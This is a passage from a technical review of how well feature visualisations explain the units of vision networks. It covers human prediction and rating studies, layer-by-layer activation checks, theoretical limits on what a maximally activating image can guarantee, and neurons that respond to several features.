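This kind of test favours natural exemplars in one respect, because participants can succeed by looking for an overall resemblance. The strongly activating photographs they must identify come from the same dataset as the exemplars and activate the unit almost as strongly. Suppose a neuron responds to gravel, and 90% of the photographs that activate it strongly also show a lizard, while weakly activating photographs show neither. A participant who wrongly concludes that the neuron detects lizards would be right in those 90% of trials and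 could guess correctly in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95%.

High accuracy can also depend on the choice of extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s, one trained in the style of CLIP. They kept the same references but replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic images, accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-50 fell close to chance in the harder test.

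The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak in each distribution, with no separate bump at high activations. They take this as a sign that the harder photographs belong to the same kind of response, but this is weak evidence because responses to two different things can easily blend into one smooth distribution. Either way, participants who had seen only extreme images understood little about how the unit behaves on less extreme ones.

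Units that were easy to interpret in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder ones. Across the units of a network, accuracy with natural exemplars was also only weakly to moderately correlated with accuracy with synthetic images, with correlations ranging from 0.11 for ResNet-50 to 0.46 for WideResNet-50. A unit that looks uninterpretable with one method may therefore be understandable with the other.

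### Units from vision transformers

The two remaining networks were vision transformers, an ordinary ViT-B and one trained in the style of CLIP. Zimmermann and colleagues followed Ghiasi and colleagues in taking all their transformer units from feedforward layers, but they don't specify whether a unit is a coordinate before or after the layer's second matrix. With natural exemplars, participants did slightly worse on the ordinary ViT than on GoogLeNet, a much older and smaller network. But most differences between networks were not significant, and the study was sized to detect differences of about 10 percentage points.

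In the CLIP-style transformer, units from later layers were easier to interpret (the rank correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.64). In the ordinary ViT, the correlation was only 0.26 and not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset makes later layers more interpretable and early ones less so. Another possible reason is that participants saw whole photographs, which can hide what an early unit responds to in a single patch. This can't be the full explanation, because the CLIP-style ResNet-50 doesn't divide its input into separate patches and still showed a similar but weaker trend (0.39).

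Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images for either transformer. They found that the usual method gave incoherent images, and they rejected the recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues because it adds strong noise, which in their view amounts to a random search for activating images. That description seems too harsh, because the recipe adds the noise to temporary copies and the gradient still determines how the image changes. But Zimmermann and colleagues also report that the images became unintelligible when they removed or weakened the noise. Although they give no pictures or measurements, this suggests that the readable pictures of feedforward neurons depend heavily on the noise.

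No published experiment appears to have tested whether people learn more about a vision transformer's feedforward neurons from synthetic images or from real ones. Results from convolutional networks give some reason to expect real images to be more informative, but transformers differ in ways that could affect both methods.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 36,864 neurons of ViT-B/16 would require 1.1 million responses and cost about $130,000. The researchers released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human performance. How well people understood a unit was not reliably predicted by either of two simple measures: how sharply its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, and how rarely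 it is active.

### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) introduced a test in which participants could rely much less on overall resemblance. They saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different region covered, and judged which covering changed the unit's activation less. If one copy hides the lizard and the other hides the gravel, someone who mistakes a gravel neuron for a lizard neuron will answer wrongly. The researchers sampled units from different layers of a convolutional network and showed each participant only one type of reference image.

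Zimmermann and colleagues report that synthetic images helped participants, but no more than natural exemplars did. Synthetic images should have an advantage here, because they are usually justified as a way to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. The result is probably the strongest evidence against that justification, at least for the method from *Feature Visualization* applied to convolutional networks.

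Fel and colleagues used a version of this test to evaluate MACO, which fixes the strength of every frequency in the image. They analysed the answers of 174 online participants, after excluding 17 others who scored significantly below chance. Each participant did 57 trials, covering 19 classes for each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT. The units were class outputs, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "computer mouse". One group saw MACO images with a transparency mask that fades out unimportant areas, another saw them without the mask, and a third saw images made by rescaling frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*. A control group saw no visualisations.

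The control group was important because people can often guess the answer from the photograph alone. In a pilot with 42 participants, one square covered the region that affected the unit most and the other the region that affected it least, which was often background. Participants who saw no visualisations were still right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues made the task harder by placing the second square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

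The results are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The last column of the table shows the equivalent accuracies for someone who would be right 60% of the time without any pictures. The 60% baseline is only illustrative.

| Compared with no pictures | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if 60% without pictures |
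|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Rescaled frequencies | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than rescaled frequencies and no pictures. Rescaled frequencies didn't differ significantly from no pictures, but may still have helped. The difference between these two conditions, calculated from the other comparisons, was 0.26, about twice the standard error of 0.13 in those comparisons. It would have been borderline without the correction for multiple comparisons.

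The ViT was the hardest network to predict. The log-odds of a correct prediction were 0.49 lower for the ViT than for ResNet-50, and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. Someone who was right 75% of the time on ResNet-50 would be right about 65% of the time on the ViT. But these figures are averages over all four groups, including the one that saw no pictures. The ViT's responses may agree less with common sense about which part of a photograph matters, in which case its visualisations needn't be worse than the other networks'.

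Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks. The study supports this only indirectly for the ViT, because they used a statistical model in which each method helps by the same amount, in log-odds, on every network. A model they fitted that allowed the benefit to differ between networks did almost equally well by their criterion, so the data hardly distinguish between the two. The study had no group that saw natural exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO now helps people as much as real images do.

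The choice of class outputs also limits what the study can show about neurons. Once participants recognise broccoli in a visualisation, they can look for the copy of the photograph in which more of the broccoli is visible. They do not have this help with an unnamed neuron in the fifth block. For a class output, the visualisation therefore has to show the right object, but it does not have to reveal anything unexpected about the network.

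Görgün and colleagues ran a smaller prediction test for VITAL, which matches an image's activations to those of real photographs. The test had 42 participants and covered only ResNet-50, with four class outputs and nine internal units.

| Method | Class outputs | Inner units | Average confidence for inner units (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
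| Rescaled frequencies | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |

The percentages and the study's design are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the inner units, which would mean that VITAL beat MACO by only three answers on the class outputs and eight on the inner units. If all the answers were independent, the difference for inner units would be about 1.9 standard errors. The study tested only nine inner units, so the difference might not hold for others. Görgün and colleagues also report no control group that answered without visualisations. Participants in the pilot by Fel and colleagues reached 83% without any, so it is hard to know how much of the high accuracy in the VITAL study came from the visualisations.

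### Rating how clear a picture looks

The larger study by Görgün and colleagues had 58 volunteers and relied on ratings and descriptions. It had three parts:

- Participants saw the name of a class and scored from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture reflected it.
- They saw photographs that strongly activated a unit inside the network and scored how well the synthetic pictures matched them.
- They saw a picture without any label and described it in a word or a short phrase. A language-processing model then measured how close the description was to the true class name.

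VITAL did best in all three parts. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the class name weakens the first part by telling participants what to look for, since people easily find an object in a vague picture once they know what it should be. The second part has a more serious problem, because VITAL's pictures are designed to resemble strongly activating photographs.

The third part is the most informative. VITAL's median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods, and its worst pictures typically scored around 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. People could evidently recognise the intended object without help. But the scores only measure how recognisable the pictures are, and a picture can be recognisable as a dog without showing which parts of a dog the classifier uses.

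Zhou and colleagues asked four people to rate images from EnergyDPS, which guides a diffusion model with the unit's activation. For each of 100 features of their convolutional network, the raters saw sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
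|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Human 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Human 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Human 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The paper gives average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, but these match the averages of the first three raters only. The averages for all four are about 2.88 and 2.02. More importantly, much of the gap comes from the third rater, who gave nearly all the MACO images the lowest possible score. Without that rater, the averages are 2.65 and 2.35. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, so the evidence that it scores higher is fairly convincing, but with four raters the size of the difference is very uncertain.

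The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods, as measured by their spread in a CLIP model's text representation. This isn't good evidence about the unit, because the agreement could come from the diffusion model, which tends to produce complete, familiar objects. People who see the same familiar object will describe it in similar words, even if the unit responds to only part of it. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask the raters to predict activations.

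Ratings of real images can be useful for comparing units because the photographs all come from the same dataset. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses them to compare sparse autoencoder latents with neurons, its term for the raw coordinates of the same vectors. Its researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated photographs without knowing which kind of unit they came from. Raters answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether they could interpret the unit.

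Both groups found latents significantly more interpretable than raw coordinates in every layer. Interpretability was generally higher in early and late layers than in middle ones, where some latents responded to abstract properties such as the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* showed its raters the most strongly activating patch as well as the whole photograph, which may be why early layers were rated highly. The comparison doesn't cover feedforward neurons, because the raw coordinates belong to the vectors between blocks.

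### Whether synthetic and real images complement each other

Defenders of synthetic images usually argue that they don't need to replace exemplars. Fel and colleagues accept that real images have proved more useful in experiments, but attribute this partly to synthetic images being unrealistic and partly to researchers using them in isolation. They recommend combining synthetic images with other tools. Their website shows each visualisation of a direction in ResNet-50 alongside the photograph fragments that best match that direction. They hope this will discourage viewers from settling on the first explanation that fits.

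The defence is plausible because the two methods tend to go wrong in different ways. Exemplars for a gravel neuron may also contain lizards, and a synthetic image may contain leftover noise or fine patterns that no photograph has. If both show gravel, then gravel is a better candidate for what the neuron responds to than anything that appears in only one of them. Zimmermann and colleagues also found low correlations between the two methods, which suggests that each makes some units understandable that the other doesn't.

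But this reasoning requires the synthetic image to be reasonably independent of the photographs. VITAL and EnergyDPS can both reproduce the lizard along with the gravel, so agreement between their images and the photographs is weaker evidence. Methods with weaker assumptions are a more independent check, but people find their images the hardest to interpret.

If the defence is right, experiments should also show that people who see four exemplars and four synthetic images predict a unit's responses better than people who see eight exemplars. For vision transformers, the closest evidence is the experiment by Gu and colleagues on sparse autoencoder latents, which used a language model in place of human participants. On photographs of birds, adding decoded pictures to the top photographs helped the language model less than adding photographs with low activation. Photographs of lizards on grass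 and of empty gravel roads may therefore be more useful than a synthetic image for finding out whether a neuron responds to lizards or gravel.

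## Whether a maximally activating input explains responses to ordinary inputs

People may fail to predict a unit's behaviour from a synthetic image because the image is hard to interpret. The network may also process the image so differently from a photograph that even a perfect interpretation would reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing activations inside the network, without human viewers. They also proved that an input that maximises a function can guarantee little about the function's other values.

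### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an image made for the "cat" output explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a sanity check and ran it on GoogLeNet, which they call by its other name, Inception-V1:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and construct ten images for each class output, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
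2. Run these images through the network, along with photographs that the network classifies correctly, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, correlate the activations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthetic image of its class.
4. Average the correlations of each kind and rescale them.

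Step 3 uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Activations of (5, 3, 1, 0) and (90, 8, 2, 1) have a correlation of 1, so a synthetic image's stronger activations do not by themselves lower its correlation with a photograph. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample.

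Write $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{vis}}$ for the three average correlations in a layer. The score for that layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of the same class correlate at 0.40, photographs of different classes at 0.30, and synthetic images with photographs of their class at 0.31, the score is 0.1.

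The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a synthetic cat. The score rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could have unusual edges and textures, which would explain low scores in early layers. But scores stayed low in later layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues add that even a high score in a late layer doesn't show that the activations arose in the same way.

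They chose class outputs because the training labels determine what each one should respond to. For a neuron inside the network, it would be unclear which photographs to use for comparison.

Unfamiliar content alone does not explain why synthetic images fail the check. The researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same NINCO class still had more similar activations than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. However, synthetic images may be much further from anything in the training data than NINCO photographs are.

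The low scores may partly reflect layout, because the correlation compares activations position by position. The largest layer in the comparison has 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, or 802,816 values. A synthetic image that repeats cat faces from edge to edge would match a photograph of one cat poorly, even if both activated the same channels. Later layers have coarser grids, so some of the rise in the last third could occur because position matters less there. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

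An image can also score low and still be right about the unit. In the earlier example of a unit with activation $c + 2d$, the optimised image relied mostly on the fine pattern, while photographs activate the unit mainly through the coarse one. The image correctly reflects the unit's weights but doesn't show which pattern produces the activation in practice, so it would score low.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. That conclusion is too broad for an experiment on ten class outputs of one convolutional network with one visualisation method. The mismatch is still large for that network and method, and it is consistent with the finding that people learned more from real images.

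### Pictures that pass the check

Within months, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied in *Prototype Generation* that better settings solve the problem. They also visualised class outputs, but optimised pixels instead of Fourier coefficients, penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, and tuned the random transformations to make the activations more natural. They used GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, which are both convolutional networks.

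They compared each picture's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class, for 11 classes. The mean correlation was 0.54 for their pictures and 0.50 for individual photographs. For three classes on ResNet-18, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.61 for their pictures and between 0.22 and 0.33 for pictures made with the *Feature Visualization* method. They also measured the absolute differences between activations, which take activation strength into account. By that measure, their pictures were closer to the class average than individual photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and in about two thirds of GoogLeNet's.

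A synthetic image can score as more natural than a photograph by matching the class average. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the class average plus individual variation of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the class average. An image that reproduced only the average would beat real photographs in both comparisons, with a correlation of about 0.71 with individual photographs and 1 with the average. A high score therefore shows that an image contains what photographs of a class have in common, but not that it resembles any particular photograph.

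Tagade and Rumbelow's results are good evidence that the failure on GoogLeNet depends on the method and isn't inherent in activation maximisation. Their objective doesn't directly reward similarity, which makes the result more convincing, but they chose the transformations with similarity in mind. They also used a different reference from the original check, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

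Other methods make similarity part of the objective. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximises

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert a(\tau(x)) - a(\tau(x_0))\rVert,$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation, $a$ gives the activations of an intermediate layer and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The resulting images followed the class's usual pattern of activations more closely than natural images did on average. When $\lambda$ was zero, they drifted towards the patterns of conventional visualisations. When it was very large, they stayed close to the original photograph.

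The case of a large $\lambda$ shows that a visualisation can pass the check without explaining much about a unit. Unchanged photographs pass easily, including those that activate a unit most, but they can leave it unclear what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give an example in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to grass. A synthetic image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

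VITAL would have an even greater advantage, because it is designed to match the activations of reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues did not run the check in their main experiments, but they mapped the activations in the layer before the output for five breeds of dog. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while pictures made by rescaling frequencies collapsed to a single point far from all the photographs. Pictures from DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of the network's activations, landed among the right photographs too, but a dog was hard to recognise in them. Natural activations late in the network therefore don't guarantee that a person can recognise what a picture shows.

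### Vision transformers

Nobody appears to have published the layer-by-layer check for a transformer. Geirhos and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and note that the results might differ for other architectures.

The nearest evidence comes from Görgün and colleagues, who found that ViT-L/16 assigned most pictures made by MACO or by rescaling frequencies to the wrong class. Most of these pictures therefore didn't produce the same output as photographs of their class, but this doesn't show where in the network the difference begins. VITAL's near-perfect result doesn't establish that a network processes its pictures as it does photographs, because a network can reach the right class in more than one way.

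The check would need some changes to work on a feedforward neuron. A neuron has no class, so the photographs that activate it most would have to replace the photographs of the same class, and randomly chosen photographs could provide the lower baseline. Averaging each earlier neuron's activation over the patches would also help, since a synthetic image often repeats a feature everywhere.

Rank correlation is a poor choice for comparing activations after a GELU. A pre-activation of −3 gives an output of about −0.004, while −0.75 gives −0.17, so the more strongly suppressed neuron ranks higher. In a layer where most neurons are inactive, these tiny differences would determine much of the ranking. Ranking the pre-activations or using cosine similarity would avoid the problem.

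### Realistic pictures can still activate neurons differently

Visualisations made with a diffusion model look much more like photographs, but Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, provide some evidence against assuming that a network processes them like photographs. They trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, to recognise scenes and studied the 64 neurons of its last dense layer.

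For each of 793 test photographs, the researchers generated two counterparts with versions of Stable Diffusion. They made one from a text prompt that named the scene and listed the objects in the photograph, and the other from a similar prompt and the photograph itself, which preserved most of the layout. They then counted the neurons whose average activation was lower for the generated images than for the photographs, and did the same for compressed and blurred copies of the photographs.

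| Images compared with the original photographs | Neurons with lower average activation, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Generated from text | 42 |
| Generated from text and the photograph | 53 |
| JPEG compression | 12 |
| Mild blur | 22 |
| Medium blur | 37 |

If the generated images made no systematic difference, about 32 neurons would have had lower activations. The count of 53 is far above that, but 42 is not much above the 37 for medium blur. Sen Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that loss of fine detail may therefore explain part of the effect. They also noticed distortions in some images generated from photographs, especially low-resolution ones.

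Some of their other comparisons exaggerate the difference. Among neurons that responded to the photograph at 80% or more of their maximum, the image generated from text gave a lower activation in 96% of cases. But a neuron chosen for its unusually strong response to one image tends to respond less to almost any other version of it, and for these neurons even JPEG compression lowered the activation in 68% of cases.

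A fairer comparison uses only neurons that the researchers had labelled with a concept, such as "bathtub" or "skyscraper", that matched an object in the photograph. For these neurons, the photograph gave the higher activation in 66% of the pairs with images generated from text and 74% of those with images generated from photographs, compared with 48% for JPEG copies. This is better evidence of a real difference, though an image generator may also omit or shrink some of the objects in its prompt.

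The general drop in activation was less clear in a second experiment, which used ResNet50V2, another dataset of scenes and a newer image generator, FLUX.1. About half of the 64 neurons had lower average activations for generated images: 34 for images generated from text and 31 for images generated from photographs. Neurons with a matching concept still tended to respond more to the photographs, in 69% and 57% of pairs. So the effect seems to be concentrated in neurons relevant to an image, and its size depends on the network and the generator.

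The study doesn't include feature visualisations, so its relevance to methods such as EnergyDPS and DEXTER is an inference. Those methods use the unit's activation to guide the generator. This can compensate for a weaker response, but it may also distort the picture, for instance by making the tennis ball larger or more vivid than in any photograph. A reasonable precaution is to compare the finished picture's activations with those of photographs throughout the network, not only at the unit of interest.

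### What the extremes of a function leave open

The experiments so far concern particular networks and methods, but Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation could guarantee if the optimisation worked perfectly. In their theory, a unit is a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ values between 0 and 1 and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A visualisation provides the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and the activation at each.

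This is generous, since a real optimiser may stop at a local peak and researchers often show only the maximum. The viewer then uses a rule, which the paper calls a decoder, to predict the activation for every other input. The theory doesn't limit how sophisticated this rule can be.

Suppose there is only one input value, $x$, between 0 and 1. Think of it as the contrast of a pattern, with 0 for a grey image and 1 for the pattern at full strength. Here are two possible units:

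$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad g(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so both can have the same visualisation. At half contrast, however, $f$ is completely off and $g$ is fully on. Any prediction for $x = 0.5$ must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each function has a flat stretch where other inputs tie with the minimum or maximum. Giving the flat stretches a tiny slope removes the ties and changes the values at 0.5 only slightly, to 0.01 and 0.99, say.)

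This example is close to the proof of the paper's main results, which are as follows:

- **Proposition 1.** Always predicting the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. This rule ignores what the two images look like.
- **Theorem 1.** For several broad kinds of function, including neural networks, no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule the viewer uses and whatever function they visualise, some function of the same kind has the same visualisation, and for some input the rule's prediction of it is wrong by at least half the range.
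- **Theorem 2.** The viewer can't even be sure of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The only exceptions are functions that never change.

Together, Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 mean that, as far as guarantees go, seeing the images adds nothing to knowing the two activation values.

### How much one would need to know in advance

Guarantees become possible only if the viewer already knows a lot about the function. Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten cases:

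| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict the activation, even roughly? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
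| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee. It doesn't mean that every prediction will be wrong.

Convexity helps a little, by reducing the smallest error that a rule can guarantee at the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.25. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its minimum and maximum, which rules out $g$ in the example. But $f(x) = \max(0, 2x-1)$ and the straight line $x$ are both still possible, and they differ by 0.5 at the midpoint.

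A limit on the slope can help more. Both $f$ and $g$ have a slope of 2 where they rise. If we knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only a straight line could rise from 0 to 1, and the visualisation would determine the function completely. For an image, a limit just below 2 would mean that changing every pixel by 0.05 could shift the activation by no more than a tenth of its range. Ordinary networks are unlikely to satisfy this, since changes of that size made ViT-B/16 label a ladybug a monarch butterfly. Adversarial training tends to reduce the slope, which may be one reason people found images from an adversarially trained network more useful.

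The result for linear functions is surprising, because the maximum of a linear unit is supposed to be a picture of its weights. That holds when the optimiser fixes the length of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, but the theory limits each pixel separately. Consider two units that each look at two pixels:

$$u = 0.98\,x_1 + 0.02\,(1 - x_2), \qquad v = 0.02\,x_1 + 0.98\,(1 - x_2).$$

Both $u$ and $v$ reach their maximum when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum when the colours are reversed. They therefore have the same visualisation, although $u$ depends almost entirely on the first pixel and $v$ on the second. When both pixels are white, $u$ is 0.98 and $v$ is 0.02. With a limit on pixel values and enough steps, an optimiser pushes every pixel that affects the unit, however slightly, to its limit, so features that hardly affect the unit can look as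 prominent as those that dominate it. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make predictions for linear functions more reliable.

The results also apply to visualisations that show several local maxima or the dataset images with the highest activation, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. Real photographs therefore have no advantage in theory, although they pass the sanity check automatically. In the example with $f$ and $g$, measuring the activation at half contrast would identify the unit. Examples with moderate activation can thus be more informative than additional examples with extreme activation.

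### Guarantees and trained networks

These are worst-case results. They show that functions that would mislead the viewer exist, but not that training produces them. Theorem 1 covers networks trained to minimise their average error, but its proof relies on training data constructed so that a function like $f$ or $g$ has the lowest possible average error. It doesn't show that ImageNet is such a dataset.

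The theory also takes the worst case over inputs, measuring a rule by its largest error on any possible image. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so a rule could fail badly on some of these noise-like images and still work for almost every photograph. The argument that a maximally activating image is untypical of the images that activate a unit is separate, because it concerns the inputs rather than how the function behaves between them.

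Geirhos and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. This is a fair point, since units that ignore a faint pattern or saturate early are ordinary. But the researchers concede that they don't know how often training leads to functions that would mislead a viewer. Finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data, and they leave it as an open problem.

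There is some evidence that visualisations are more informative for trained units than they are in the worst case. People who saw synthetic images for GoogLeNet's units usually picked the right photograph, though the photographs had extremely high or low activations. This result is consistent with the theorems, which imply that the same people would do badly on some other function with the same visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues point out that viewers can't know in advance which kind of function they are looking at.

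The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. They ran activation maximisation from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a linear unit. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when later steps were included, and another measure of linearity, based on the whole path from the photograph to the finished image, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

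Tagade and Rumbelow object that no evaluation meets the standard set by the theorems. Two models can give identical answers on a test set and still differ on some future input, yet nobody concludes that test sets are useless. Tagade and Rumbelow recommend using visualisation alongside quantitative tests.

The comparison with test sets is only partly right. A test set can't guarantee the answer for any particular input, but a randomly sampled one can be used to estimate average accuracy. If someone's predictions are right for 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, their accuracy on similar photographs is very probably within about 3 percentage points of that. A maximally activating image is chosen deliberately rather than at random, so it supports no such estimate. Tagade and Rumbelow are right, however, that a method that often gives useful hints shouldn't be discarded just because it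 offers no guarantee.

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations become misleading while its responses to photographs hardly change. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against using visualisations to audit a model that someone else has trained.

For other purposes, they recommend using visualisations to explore rather than confirm, and always combining them with other methods, such as looking at dataset examples. Ghiasi and colleagues did this for the gravel neuron in ViT-B/16, checking their guess from its synthetic image against its activation map on a real photograph.

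## Whether a neuron stands for a single feature

An activation map can confirm that a neuron responds to gravel, but it can't rule out that the neuron also responds to something quite different. The synthetic image and the map can then agree perfectly but show only one of the things the neuron responds to.

### One picture for two features

Suppose a neuron in a vision transformer has an activation of 5 at any patch showing part of a cat and 4 at any patch showing part of a car. Summed over 196 patches, its activation is 980 for an image full of cats and 784 for an image full of cars. Any mixture of the two falls in between, so the image that maximises the total shows only cats.

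The two features can also combine within one patch. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the vector that enters the feedforward layer, and layer normalisation keeps the length of that vector roughly fixed. Let $c$ and $k$ be the amounts of cat and car in the vector, along perpendicular directions, with $c^2 + k^2 = 1$. The GELU hardly changes large positive values, so the activation is about

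$$5c + 4k,$$

which is highest at $c \approx 0.78$ and $k \approx 0.62$. Its value there is $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$, more than for a pure cat or a pure car. If some image can produce this vector, activation maximisation will favour a blend that resembles neither animal nor vehicle, and a viewer may well take it for a third thing.

A neuron may respond to several features even if nearly all the photographs that activate it most show only one. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, which are equally common, and its activations are normally distributed with a mean of 5 for cats and 4 for cars, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. More than 99% of the photographs with activations above 5.5 then show cats. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until one examines examples with lower activation.

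### Looking for the other pictures

One remedy is to run the optimisation from several starting points, since each run tends to climb to the nearest peak. But if one random start in ten leads to the car, a set of nine runs will miss it 39% of the time. Erhan and colleagues found that most of nine runs ended at roughly the same pattern, which is therefore weak evidence that a unit has one meaning. In the blended case, extra starts don't help, because $5c + 4k$ has only one peak.

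*Feature Visualization* describes earlier work that started from varied photographs instead of noise, with limited success. It recommends optimising several images together and penalising their similarity. For images $x_a$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_a f(x_a) - \lambda \sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $G_a$ is the image's Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. To fill in an entry, one multiplies the two channels' activations at each position and adds up the products. The table thus records which channels are active together but not where, so moving a cat across the picture doesn't count as making it different.

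Optimising a diverse set of images, rather than just one, changed the interpretation of a unit in GoogLeNet. The single image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Dataset examples broadly supported this guess, including a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the diverse images showed all three.

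However, a penalty on similarity rewards any difference between images, whether or not it corresponds to a second meaning. With the cat and car activations above, two identical cats score $10 - 2\lambda$, while a cat and a car with no similarity score 9, so the car is preferred only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. But suppose the optimiser can also add odd textures to the second cat, which lowers its activation to 4.5 and its similarity to the first cat to 0.3. This pair scores $9.5 - 0.6\lambda$, which is higher than both alternatives when $\lambda$ is between about 0.36 and 0.83. The cat and car score highest only under a stronger penalty, and for a unit with just one meaning, a penalty that strong would produce distorted cats.

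*Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes appeared in some images, and that the images for a unit that responds to balls didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The paper suggests that methods based on a dataset may split features more naturally.

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues sort 1,000 image patches into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and make a separate picture for each group. This worked on examples from ResNet-50. However, k-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so it will also divide the patches of a neuron that responds only to cats, perhaps into faces and bodies. It also can't find a meaning that is missing from the patches.

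### How common mixed neurons are

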